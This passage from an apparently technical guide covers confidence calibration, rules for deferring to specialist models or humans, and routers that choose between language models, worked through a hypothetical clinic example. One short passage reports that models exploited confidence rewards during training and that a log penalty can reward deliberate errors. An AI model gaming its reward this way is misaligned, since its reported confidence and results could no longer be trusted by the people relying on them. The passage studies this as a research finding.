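The models in the benchmark, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current products. The automatic grader also agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Still, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It found that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but often failed to abstain when it wasn't. A probe of those internal representations might therefore flag some unsolvable questions that the system answers confidently.

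Telling models when not to answer also helps. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this, the models abstained more often without many more needless refusals.

### Training that rewards honest confidence

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ and receives

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

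where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness and the second is the Brier penalty.

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by reporting its confidence accurately and by finding the answer most likely to be right. When an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating 50% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.25, while stating 92% gives only 0.07.

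*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence but, because it has no upper limit, can make a deliberate error score better than an honest answer. With a 50% chance of being right, an honest model would expect to score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, whereas deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. Under the Brier penalty, the honest answer has the higher expected score, 0.25 compared with 0.

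*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula from a confidence target. If a developer rewards a model for answering only when its confidence is above a threshold, and averages that reward evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the average equals correctness minus the Brier penalty. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and applies a version of the Brier score to the token in which the model states its confidence.

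*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on practical datasets exploited some confidence rewards, which the earlier work on RLCR had considered possible but hadn't clearly observed. The mathematical guarantee is also limited to the kind of questions used in training. A specialist rewarded for reporting its confidence accurately on drug interactions hasn't been trained to do so on kidney disease, so its developer should include questions from outside its field in training.

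### Testing at the edge of the field

To find where the specialist's competence ends, the clinic should test it on several groups of questions and report the results for each group separately. The most informative questions are just outside the specialist's field, because they are similar enough to questions in the field for the specialist to attempt them.

| Group | Example | What a good signal does |
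|---|---|---|
| Inside the field | Is this antibiotic safe with this blood thinner? | Matches the share of right answers and is lower on the wrong ones |
| Just outside | Does this antibiotic need a lower dose in kidney failure? | Falls as far as accuracy falls |
| Far outside | What is causing this rash? | Is low |
| Missing details | Is my new tablet safe with my blood thinner? | Prompts a request for the name |
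| False premise | Is this drug safe with one that doesn't exist? | Prompts the system to point out the problem |

Pharmacists can write questions just outside the field by changing one feature of a real drug-interaction question, such as replacing the second drug with a food, a herbal remedy or an illness. They should also include questions about drugs approved after the specialist's training ended. A few hundred questions in each of the first two groups would be a reasonable start. People who haven't seen the system's replies should agree on the correct answers.

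The clinic then runs the specialist on every question and records each answer with every confidence signal it can obtain. Most buyers can get stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers, but they can use probes and token probabilities only if the vendor allows it. For each signal and group, the clinic computes accuracy, calibration error and AUROC. It should do the same for the generalist, because a drop in the specialist's accuracy matters less if the generalist does no better.

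A pooled AUROC isn't enough because, as shown earlier, a specialist that only recognises its own topic can score 0.69. The clinic should also compare each signal with a crude one, such as the length of the question or whether it names two drugs. The ALFWorld agents' confidence performed worse than a simple count of steps, and a clinic has no reason to pay for ten answers to every question if a list of drug names works as well.

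If the clinic adjusts the confidence scores or sets a cut-off, it should use one half of the questions to do so and keep the other half for checking the result. Otherwise it will fit the scores and cut-off to chance features of its own test questions. The choice of cut-off also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which belongs with the rule for passing questions on.

The test's results are imprecise when the specialist gives few wrong answers. A specialist that gets 92% of 300 drug questions right makes only 24 mistakes, and an AUROC of 0.80 based on 24 mistakes could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. Calibration estimates are also imprecise in small samples, and a bin of 30 answers that are 90% right has a margin of error of about 11 points. Including questions just outside the field also helps, because the specialist gets more of them wrong.

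## Setting the rule for keeping a question or passing it on

If the generalist's confidence in an answer is 80%, the clinic still needs a rule for whether to use that answer or ask the specialist. The clinic sets this rule by comparing the expected loss from each choice.

### The deferral inequality

Call the system that currently has the question the holder. Let $p$ be the probability that the holder would answer correctly and $q$ the probability that the other system would. A wrong answer costs $L$. Handing the question over costs $c$, which covers the delay and the price of running a second system. The expected costs are:

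$$\text{keep: } (1-p)L \qquad\qquad \text{pass on: } (1-q)L + c$$

Passing the question on is cheaper when $(1-q)L + c < (1-p)L$, which simplifies to

$$q - p > \frac{c}{L}$$

A system should therefore pass a question on only if the other system's probability of error is lower than its own by at least the cost of the handover divided by the cost of an error.

In the running example, suppose that a wrong answer costs 100 and a handover costs 5 (all figures in the example are illustrative). The margin is then 5 percentage points. On drug questions, the generalist is right 80% of the time and the specialist 92%, so keeping a question has an expected cost of 20 and passing it on costs 8 + 5 = 13. On other medical questions, the generalist is right 85% of the time and the specialist 50%, so keeping a question costs 15 and passing it on costs 50 + 5 = 55. The generalist should therefore pass on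 the drug questions and keep the rest.

The required margin depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If that penalty were only 40, the specialist would need a lead of 12.5 points, so its actual lead of 12 points would no longer justify the handover.

The inequality also applies only when all errors cost the same. Suppose instead that missing a dangerous interaction costs 100 and a false alarm costs 20. If the generalist's errors on drug questions were all false alarms and the specialist's were all missed interactions, keeping a question would cost 0.20 × 20 = 4 and passing it on would cost 0.08 × 100 + 5 = 13, so the generalist would be the better choice despite being less accurate. A clinic whose systems make different kinds of mistakes should compare the expected costs directly.

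### Low confidence is not enough

A system with low confidence in its answer shouldn't automatically defer, because the other system may be even less likely to answer correctly. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is very inaccurate on the kind that lacks pigment. If the doctor is even less accurate on those cases, it may be better to use the model's answer despite its uncertainty. A system with high confidence should sometimes defer, too. If the generalist has a 90% chance of being right and the specialist has a 99% chance, the generalist should pass the question on, because the specialist's lead of 9 points exceeds the margin of 5.

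The clinic may also be able to ask a human pharmacist. A system that sends a question to a person abstains, as no other AI system takes over, although researchers often call this deferring too. Suppose that the pharmacist's answer has an expected cost of 20, including her time and her occasional mistakes. The clinic should choose the cheapest of the three options:

| Question | $p$ | $q$ | Generalist keeps it | Specialist answers | Pharmacist answers |
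|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 0.80 | 0.92 | 20 | **13** | 20 |
| Other medical matter | 0.85 | 0.50 | **15** | 55 | 20 |
| Hard for both systems | 0.55 | 0.60 | 45 | 45 | **20** |

In the last row, the specialist's 5-point lead exactly offsets the cost of the handover, so the two systems are tied. Both are poor choices, though, because the pharmacist would cost less than half as much. A rule that compares only the two systems would not pass the question to the pharmacist.

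### Chow's rule

If the pharmacist is the only alternative and always costs the same amount $h$, the generalist should answer when $(1-p)L \le h$, or

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{h}{L}$$

If the penalty is $h = 20$ for passing a question on and $L = 100$ for a wrong answer, the system should answer whenever it is at least 80% likely to be right. This threshold comes from Chow's 1970 rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the model behind the rule, in which a system may abstain but incurs a penalty for doing so.

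Chow's rule decides whether to pass on a question using only the confidence of the system holding it. Madras and colleagues proved that abstaining this way is a special case of deferring, in which the other decision-maker has the same expected loss on every question. A pharmacist is probably better with common drugs than with rare ones, so the decision to ask her should also depend on the drug.

### When the probabilities are wrong

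The rule can make the wrong choice if the estimates of $p$ and $q$ are wrong. Suppose the generalist is 95% confident on drug questions but right only 80% of the time. The clinic's software would estimate the cost of keeping a drug question at 5 and the cost of passing it on at 13, so the generalist would keep it. The true cost of keeping it is 20, which is 7 more than the cost of passing it on. Over the 300 drug questions, the extra cost is 2,100, or the cost of 21 wrong answers.

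Smaller errors may do no harm. The generalist keeps a drug question only when its confidence is at least 87%, so an estimate of 85% instead of 80% wouldn't change the decision. If the estimates for both systems are too high by the same amount, the difference between them is still right, but the comparison with the pharmacist would be wrong because her cost doesn't depend on the estimates.

Chow's rule has the same weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions if the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. A clinic that finds its generalist overconfident only on drug questions could likewise require higher confidence on those and keep its existing threshold for all other questions.

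The rule also requires an estimate of $q$, which the generalist can't get from its confidence in its own answer. Estimating $q$ requires a record of how often the specialist was right on similar questions.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a family of methods that use examples to train a system to decide whether to answer a question or pass it to another decision-maker. Each example contains a question, the right answer and the other decision-maker's answer. Papers call the other decision-maker the "expert", which in the research is usually a person but can also be a program.

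Madras and colleagues introduced the approach by training a model to reduce the loss of the whole system, which is the model's own loss on the cases it keeps plus the expert's loss on the cases it passes on. They tested this with simulated experts who were highly accurate, strongly biased or inconsistent. Their models made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even when the expert was flawed.

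Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a way to train such a system with a stronger mathematical guarantee. Their system has a classifier $h$, which answers a question $x$, and a rejector $r$, which equals 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. If $y$ is the right answer and $m$ is the expert's answer, the system's error rate is

$$P\bigl(h(x) \ne y \text{ and } r(x) = 0\bigr) + P\bigl(m \ne y \text{ and } r(x) = 1\bigr)$$

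They proved that deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer gives the lowest possible error rate. Except for how it treats ties, this rule is the deferral inequality with a handover cost of zero. Their method can also include a handover cost.

It is hard to train a network by counting its mistakes. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps that reduce a loss, but a small step usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so the count doesn't show which step to take. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to reduce.

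Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The network gives a score $g_i$ to every answer and a score $g_\perp$ to deferring. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_k e^{g_k}}$$

The sum includes the score for deferring. The loss on one example is

$$-\log s_y - \mathbb{1}[m = y]\,\log s_\perp$$

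where $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the network for giving a large share to the right answer. The second rewards it for giving a large share to deferring, but only on examples that the expert got right.

This loss is "consistent", which means that a network that minimises its average value makes the same decisions as the best possible rule. At the minimum, if the best answer is right with probability $p$ and the expert with probability $q$, the best answer gets a share of $p/(1+q)$ and deferring gets $q/(1+q)$. The denominators are the same, so the option more likely to be right always gets the larger share. On a drug question, the shares are 0.80/1.92 ≈ 0.42 and 0.92/1.92 ≈ 0.48, so the network defers.

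The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that consistency may not guarantee much when the network is too simple to represent the best rule.

### Training the systems together or separately

In one-stage training, the classifier and the rejector learn together. Mozannar and Sontag argue that this helps a model with limited capacity by letting it concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong. They also tested an alternative that trains a classifier as usual, trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers if the expert's estimated chance of being right is higher than the classifier's.

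They compared training together with training separately on 200 simulated problems, using models too simple to learn every case. Training together raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points, but this gain required a modified loss that stops the classifier from learning cases the expert gets right. Versions of the loss that kept those cases only matched the accuracy of separate training.

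One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a simulated expert who always recognised five of the classes and guessed on the others. After training on 2,000 photographs, the one-stage system got 70.1% right and the separately trained one 62.3%. With the full training set, the one-stage system's average advantage across simulated experts was only about one percentage point. On a test of detecting hate speech in tweets, the one-stage system scored 92.9% and the separately trained one 92.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. One-stage training therefore seems to help most when data is scarce or the model is small.

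In two-stage training, the systems that answer questions already exist, and only the component that chooses between them learns. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, point out that retraining large models can cost too much, and that their developers may have trained them on private data that nobody else can use. A clinic that buys both its generalist and its specialist has to use two-stage training for these reasons. Choosing system $k$ then costs

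$$\mathbb{1}[\text{system } k \text{ is wrong}] + \beta_k$$

where $\beta_k$ is the cost of using that system. An error costs 1 on this scale, so $\beta_k$ plays the part of $c/L$, which is 0.05 for the drug specialist.

With either kind of training, a rule that improves overall accuracy can still shift errors onto one group of people. In the tweet experiment, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. This gap in false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups, but it grew to 0.449 when they combined the two by comparing confidence. With a different simulated expert, who was less accurate on the other tweets, the combined system's gap was 0.151. A clinic should therefore check the combined system's errors for each group of patients,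 even if it has already checked the classifier and the expert separately.

### CoDoC and deferral to clinicians

CoDoC is an early medical example of two-stage training, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023. It decides whether to accept an AI system's reading of a medical image or leave the case to clinicians. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it needs only three things for each past case:

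- the AI system's score, from 0 (certain that there is no disease) to 1 (certain that there is)
- the clinician's opinion
- the truth, for example from a biopsy

CoDoC doesn't need the images or access to the AI system's inner workings, and a few hundred cases are typically enough to train it.

From these cases, CoDoC learns how the accuracy of the AI system compares with that of clinicians at each score. It typically accepts the AI system's reading when the score is very low or very high and defers to a clinician in between. The boundaries depend on the clinicians as well as the AI system. Suppose that for scores around 0.3, the AI system is right 85% of the time. If clinicians are right on 95% of the same cases, CoDoC should defer, but if they are right on only 80%, it should accept the AI system's reading. (These percentages are invented.)

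On breast-screening images from the UK, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual process, in which two people read each image and a further step settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers, and clinicians had two thirds fewer cases to read. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested, so the benefit depends on which system it is added to.

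CoDoC uses only the AI system's score to decide whether to defer to a clinician. If two images both score 0.3, it treats them alike, even if clinicians find one much easier to read than the other. A method that also used the image could separate them but would need more training data.

The tests used only past cases, and the clinicians' opinions came from their ordinary work, where they saw easy and hard cases together. Under CoDoC, they would see mostly cases that were difficult for the AI system, and would know this, which could make them more careful or more tired. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that hospitals would have to study how clinicians respond to the AI and validate the system in their own setting before using it.

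A later system built on the same idea to judge liver scarring from CT scans. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7–92.0%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, and the model was better at early scarring. When strengths differ in this way, a deferral rule can do better than either the radiologists or the model alone.

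### Several experts

The rule extends easily to more than one expert. If expert $j$ is right with probability $q_j$ and costs $c_j$ to consult, the holder should choose the smallest of

$$(1-p)L, \quad (1-q_1)L + c_1, \quad (1-q_2)L + c_2, \quad \dots$$

A less accurate expert can be the better choice if it costs less to consult. If a second drug specialist were right 90% of the time and cost 2 to consult, its expected cost would be 12, just below the first specialist's 13.

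Training is harder to extend. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the obvious way to adapt Mozannar and Sontag's loss, adding a reward for every expert that gets an example right, gives too much weight to easy questions. A question that six of eight experts answer correctly counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. Questions that nearly every expert gets right then dominate training, although the choice of expert hardly matters for them. In a simulation with 24 experts who were mostly right on the same questions, a system trained this way got 64.6% of its answers right, when about 99% was possible.

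### How training can starve a rare specialist

In 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a method named PiCCE to fix this weighting. When several experts are right about an example, PiCCE rewards only the one that currently has the highest score, so no example can count for too much. But Montreuil and colleagues found that this rule can stop the system from ever using a specialist.

They demonstrated the problem in April 2026 with a simulated system that could answer a question itself or pass it to either a generalist or a specialist. On 85% of questions, the system's own classifier was right 90% of the time and neither expert was worth asking. On the other 15%, which belonged to a rare field, the specialist was right 75% of the time, while the classifier and the generalist were each right 60% of the time. The best rule was to pass every question in the rare field to the specialist.

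After training on 7,000 examples, PiCCE passed some questions to the generalist but none to the other expert in any of five runs. Its overall accuracy was 84.3%, slightly below the 85.5% that the classifier could have achieved without either expert.

The two experts' answers in the rare field overlapped heavily:

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist right | 55% | 5% |
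| Generalist wrong | 20% | 20% |

The generalist also correctly answered 55/75, or 73%, of the questions that the specialist got right. PiCCE rewards only one expert on each of those questions. Suppose the generalist's share of the softmax is 0.3 and the specialist's is 0.2. PiCCE raises the generalist's score by an amount proportional to $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$ and lowers the specialist's by an amount proportional to $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, even though the specialist was also right. The generalist is then further ahead on the next shared question and is rewarded again. The specialist gains only when it alone is right, which happens on 20% of questions in the rare field, or 3% of the training data, too few for it to catch up.

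Outside the rare field, the generalist was right 45% of the time and the specialist 15%, which probably helped give the generalist its initial lead. Montreuil and colleagues say that this lead can come from chance differences at the start of training, but chance alone wouldn't easily explain why the generalist won all five runs.

The repair is to stop the experts' scores from competing. Montreuil and colleagues keep a softmax for the possible answers but give each expert a separate output, $u_j$, which estimates the probability that this expert is right. With $J$ experts, the loss on one example is

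$$-\log s_y - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Bigl[t_j \log u_j + (1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\Bigr]$$

Here the softmax share $s_y$ covers only the possible answers, $t_j$ is 1 if expert $j$ was right and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the experts get. When the specialist is right, training raises the specialist's estimate whether or not the generalist is also right. The system then compares the highest $u_j$ with the classifier's confidence, which amounts to estimating $p$ and each $q$ separately and then applying the deferral rule.

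With this loss, the system chose the specialist for 99.3% of questions in the rare field, and its overall accuracy rose to 87.5%. Two older methods chose it 98.8% of the time, so starvation comes from particular training methods and isn't a general problem with learning to defer. Another method never deferred.

Montreuil and colleagues designed these simulations to expose weaknesses in rival methods, so the gaps between methods are probably larger than a developer would usually see. On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts, their method scored 91.9%, against 90.8% for a classifier with no experts. All the rival methods scored lower than that classifier, so a badly trained deferral system can perform worse than a classifier that never defers.

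Montreuil and colleagues' result is compatible with Mozannar and Sontag's, even though the newer approach looks like a return to the separate estimates that Mozannar and Sontag argued against. Mozannar and Sontag found the largest benefits from joint training with one expert and a limited model or little data, while Montreuil and colleagues studied several experts competing for the same training signal. A clinic with ready-made systems can't retrain them to complement one another, so it loses little by estimating each one's accuracy separately.

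### Specialists that few questions need

A router can also neglect a specialist because few questions call for it, a problem Cortes and colleagues call expert imbalance. If drug interactions made up only 1% of the clinic's questions, a router that always chose the generalist would make the right choice 99% of the time. Each missed handover would still carry a penalty of 7, but this would add only 0.07 to the average penalty per question, which is easy to overlook in training and testing.

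When some classes are rare, developers often repeat the rare examples or penalise mistakes on them more heavily. Cortes and colleagues object that repeating examples trains the system on a different mix of questions from the one it will receive. Extra penalties cause a further problem in deferral, because the existing penalties already represent real losses. If the clinic doubled the penalty for failing to send a question to the drug specialist when it should, the router might send the specialist questions that aren't worth handing over.

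Their method, MILD, lets the developer set a different target margin for each expert. The router gives each expert a score, and its margin on an example is the right expert's score minus that of the closest competitor. A larger target for the drug specialist makes the router keep learning from drug questions even after it has begun to get them right, which leaves more room for error on new ones. MILD doesn't change the handover costs. Cortes and colleagues report clear improvements over an earlier two-stage method on four image datasets and on a task of choosing between language models, where the earlier method overused an expensive generalist.

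For the clinic, the simplest precaution is to measure how often the router chooses the specialist on questions where the specialist is the better choice. Overall accuracy isn't enough. In Montreuil and colleagues' simulation, PiCCE never used the specialist, yet its total accuracy was only about three points below the best method's.

### Experts with limited time

So far, each question sent to the pharmacist has cost 20, however many she receives. But if she can answer only 50 a day, each one she accepts delays or displaces another.

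If the limit is fixed, the clinic should send the pharmacist the questions on which she saves the most compared with the next-best option. These aren't always the questions on which the generalist is least confident. Suppose the generalist has a 50% chance of being right about a drug interaction, while the specialist has a 92% chance. The specialist's expected cost is 13, so sending the question to the pharmacist, at 20, would save nothing. The generalist is slightly more confident, at 55%, on the question that was hard for both systems, but there the pharmacist would save 45 − 20 = 25.

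If questions wait in a queue, the handover cost changes from hour to hour. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can either answer or send a question to a queue for human experts. In the best policy, the system defers when

$$(1-p)L > M(b)$$

where $b$ is the number of questions already waiting and $M(b)$ is the full cost of adding one more. This includes the cost of the review and the extra delay it causes for later questions. The system should therefore answer when $p \ge 1 - M(b)/L$, which is Chow's rule with a threshold that moves. Saketos and colleagues assume that the human experts are always right, so $q$ doesn't appear.

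Waiting costs grow faster than the queue. If each waiting question costs $w$ per round and the pharmacist finishes one question per round with probability $\mu$, the expected cost of clearing a queue of $b$ questions is

$$\frac{w\,b(b+1)}{2\mu}$$

With $w = 1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, clearing four questions costs 20 and clearing five costs 30, so the fifth question adds 10. If this raises the cost of asking the pharmacist from 20 to 30, the generalist should answer when it is at least 70% likely to be right, down from 80%. A question it is 75% likely to get right would go to the pharmacist on a quiet morning but stay with the generalist on a busy afternoon.

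The clinic may also have to learn how accurate the generalist is while using it. Saketos and colleagues consider a system that gets feedback on an answer only if it sends the question to a human, and only after the human has dealt with it. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may stop sending answers at that level for review. If that is a mistake, the system never gets the evidence that would correct it. A generalist that is 95% confident but right only 80% of the time could keep drug questions indefinitely for the same reason.

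Saketos and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by using, for each confidence level, the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the reviews so far. This estimate starts at zero, so the system sends many questions to humans at first, unless the queue is too long to justify it. As reviews accumulate, the estimate rises towards the true accuracy and the system keeps more questions. If the accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the threshold, the extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so later questions add less and less to it.

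In tests of the algorithm on mathematics and medical questions with Qwen models, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could answer every question before the next one arrived, but it became essential when they were slower. A clinic with a simpler rule can get some of the same protection by sending the pharmacist a small random sample of the generalist's answers to questions it kept. She spends some time checking answers that are mostly right, but the clinic gets evidence about questions she would otherwise never see.

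## Building a router and checking that it pays

The deferral rule compares each system's chance of being right, so using it requires estimating those chances for every question. A router has to estimate them from the question alone, while a cascade can first run one system and use its answer.

### Before or after the first answer

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 per question and a strong one costs 20. In a cascade, the cheap model answers everything and a check passes 30% of the questions on to the strong model, so the average cost is

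$$1 + 0.30 \times 20 = 7$$

A router that sent the same 30% straight to the strong model would cost 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 20 = 6.7, because the cheap model wouldn't generate answers that nobody uses. The difference is small only because the first model is cheap. If both systems cost 10, as a specialist and a generalist of similar size might, the cascade would cost 13 and the router 10. These figures leave out the router and the check, which are usually cheap. In the cascade, patients whose questions escalate also wait for two answers.

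In return, a cascade can catch mistakes that can't be predicted from the question alone. In the running example, the generalist gets 60 of the 300 drug questions wrong. Suppose a check flags 40 of those 60 wrong answers and also 40 of the 240 right ones, and the specialist then answers these 80 questions. At its usual accuracy of 92%, the specialist gets about 74 right, 34 more than the generalist did. Sending it all 300 drug questions gains only slightly more, 36. But the questions the generalist gets wrong are probably harder than average, and if the specialist gets only 70% of the 80 right, the gain falls to 16.

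That calculation applies the check only to drug questions, so the clinic would also need a router. Without one, a doubtful answer about a rash would go to a system that is right half the time.

If the generalist in a cascade gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the cascade won't escalate the question. A router can still refer that question to a specialist, because it doesn't depend on the generalist's confidence. A router's typical mistake is to misclassify a question's topic.

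### How accurate the clinic's router has to be

If the router sends every drug question to the specialist and everything else to the generalist, the clinic gets 276 + 595 = 871 right answers, compared with 835 from the generalist alone. Each drug question that the router misses costs 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12 of a right answer on average. Each question that it wrongly refers to the specialist costs 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35. If the router misplaces a share $e$ of both groups, the total is

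$$871 - e\,(300 \times 0.12 + 700 \times 0.35) = 871 - 281e$$

If the router misplaces 10% of questions, the clinic gets about 843 right answers and loses more than three quarters of the gain. At about 12.8%, using the router is no better than always asking the generalist.

The number of misplaced questions is a poor guide to the result, because a wrong referral does almost three times as much damage as a missed one:

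| Router | Drug questions missed | Other questions wrongly referred | Total misplaced | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 871 |
| Misplaces 10% of each group | 30 | 70 | 100 | 843 |
| Cautious | 90 | 14 | 104 | 855 |
| Eager | 6 | 84 | 90 | 841 |

Of the three imperfect routers, the eager one sends the fewest questions to the wrong system but leads to the fewest right answers. A developer who tunes a router for the share of questions it sends to the right system would therefore choose the wrong router.

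The same two costs give the threshold for referring a question. If the router estimates a probability $r$ that the question is about drug interactions, referring it helps when $0.12r > 0.35(1-r)$, or

$$r > \frac{0.35}{0.47} \approx 74.5\%$$

A question that is 60% likely to be about a drug interaction should stay with the generalist. If each referral also loses 0.05 of a right answer, as the handover did in the previous section, the threshold for referral rises to 0.40/0.47, or about 85%. Perfect routing then adds only 21 right answers, and a router that sends 7% of each group to the wrong system loses all 21.

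The rarer the questions in the specialist's field, the more accurate the router has to be. If drug interactions made up 5% of the clinic's questions instead of 30%, the clinic would do better without a router that misplaced more than about 1.8% of each group, even if handovers were free.

### Learning from votes and past answers

One of the simplest routers, the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) router, stores past questions with a record of which models answered each correctly. For a new question, it compares embeddings to find the most similar stored questions and picks the model that did best on them. *VDAR-Router* (2026) uses kNN as a baseline for a variant that searches for questions that are difficult in similar ways, rather than similarly worded.

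RouteLLM, which Isaac Ong and colleagues released in 2024, learned from people's preferences instead. Its main data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Each vote supplies a question, two models and a winner. One version of the router gives each model a score $s$ for question $x$ and estimates

$$P(\text{strong model wins} \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(s_{\text{strong}}(x) - s_{\text{weak}}(x)\bigr)$$

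where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The question goes to the strong model if this probability is above a threshold, and raising the threshold saves money at some cost in quality. Votes are plentiful, but they record which answer people liked. A patient usually can't tell which of two answers about her blood thinner is correct, so a clinic would need pharmacists to supply the votes.

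FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023, was an early learned cascade. A small scoring model reads the question and an answer together and estimates how reliable the answer is. The cascade stops if the score is high enough and otherwise calls the next model. Training uses questions with known answers to choose which models to include, their order and the score at which to stop, all within a budget. Both systems date from when GPT-4 was the expensive model, so their published savings are weak evidence of what they would save with today's models and prices.

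*Router-R1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as a router. The router can call several models in turn while it works on a question, and it makes more calls on questions that require combining several facts. It therefore also acts partly as an orchestrator.

### Signals inside a small model

Probes of one model's internal activations may also help predict whether a different model will be right, which would let a router judge a question without running the models it is choosing between. Bharucha and Pandhare (2026), in *ScoutRoute*, tested this with a small "scout" model that processes the question once. For each candidate model $i$, they trained a probe to estimate

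$$P_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{e} + b_i)$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ is a compressed list of the scout's activations and the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ come from questions on which they knew whether model $i$ was right. The candidates were five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including one for mathematics and one for programming.

ScoutRoute also estimates which of four benchmarks a question resembles. On mathematics and programming, it uses the designated specialist unless another model's estimate is higher by a set margin. On general knowledge and common sense, it uses the probabilities that the scout assigns to its own words. But the published formula gives every candidate the same score in those two fields, so it doesn't determine which candidate the router chooses.

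With its best scout, ScoutRoute answered 68.4% of questions correctly. Choosing a model at random got about 35%, and choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have got 82.7%. With the scout that Bharucha and Pandhare used for their main comparison, ScoutRoute got 67.8%, compared with 65.0% for the best single signal. All these percentages are consistent with a test of 323 questions, in which case that 2.8-point improvement would be nine questions.

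The results also don't show how well the best of the five models would have done alone, which is the comparison that matters most to a buyer. When ScoutRoute overrode the programming specialist, the replacement was right only 15.6% of the time. Bharucha and Pandhare take this as support for requiring a margin before switching, but they don't report how the specialist would have done on those questions, which may simply have been hard.

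Their most useful finding is that small general models, used as scouts, gave better probes than the mathematics and programming models, with AUROCs of 0.82–0.90 compared with 0.68–0.72. If this holds more widely, a clinic shouldn't use its specialist drug model to decide which questions to send to other systems.

### Disagreement between models

Most of these methods need right answers or human votes to learn from. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, tried to do without either. Since nobody knows either model's chance of being right, they use the strong model's own spread of answers as a stand-in for the truth. Write $y_w$ for the weak model's answer, and $Y_s$ and $Y_s'$ for two separate answers from the strong model. The estimated gain from escalating is then

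$$P(Y_s \ne y_w) - P(Y_s \ne Y_s')$$

The first term is how often the strong model disagrees with the weak one, and the second is how often it disagrees with itself.

Suppose the weak model grades an interaction as severe. Over many attempts, the strong model grades it as moderate 80% of the time, severe 10% and minor 10%. It disagrees with the weak model 90% of the time and with itself 34% of the time, for a score of 0.56, so escalating looks worthwhile. On another pair of drugs, the strong model gives each of four grades 25% of the time. It disagrees with the weak model 75% of the time, which looks like a good reason to escalate, but it also disagrees with itself 75% of the time. The score is zero, because the strong model is only guessing. (These figures are invented.)

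Noorani and colleagues generate many answers from the strong model only in advance, on training questions, because doing so for every question would defeat the purpose. They use these answers to train two small predictors, which estimate the two terms from the question and the weak model's answer. On mathematics, database queries and programming, their method did better at fixed limits on strong-model use than other signals that don't require known correct answers. At the limits they considered practical, it also beat a predictor trained on correct answers to detect the weak model's mistakes, which ignores whether the strong model would do better.

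They also routed single steps of longer tasks. It is often hard to tell whether a step is right, but easy to check whether two models would take the same one. In a simulated web shop, where a general model with 8 billion parameters could pass steps to a system trained for that shop, subtracting self-disagreement helped considerably. In a test of calling software tools, the stronger model also did poorly, and the subtraction made little difference.

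The shortcut depends on the second system's answers being a good stand-in for the truth. A drug specialist's answers may be good enough on drug interactions, but on rashes it could give the same wrong answer every time, and the formula would still strongly favour consulting it. The clinic could use disagreement for questions within the specialist's field, but would need another way to identify those questions.

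### Learned routers against simple baselines

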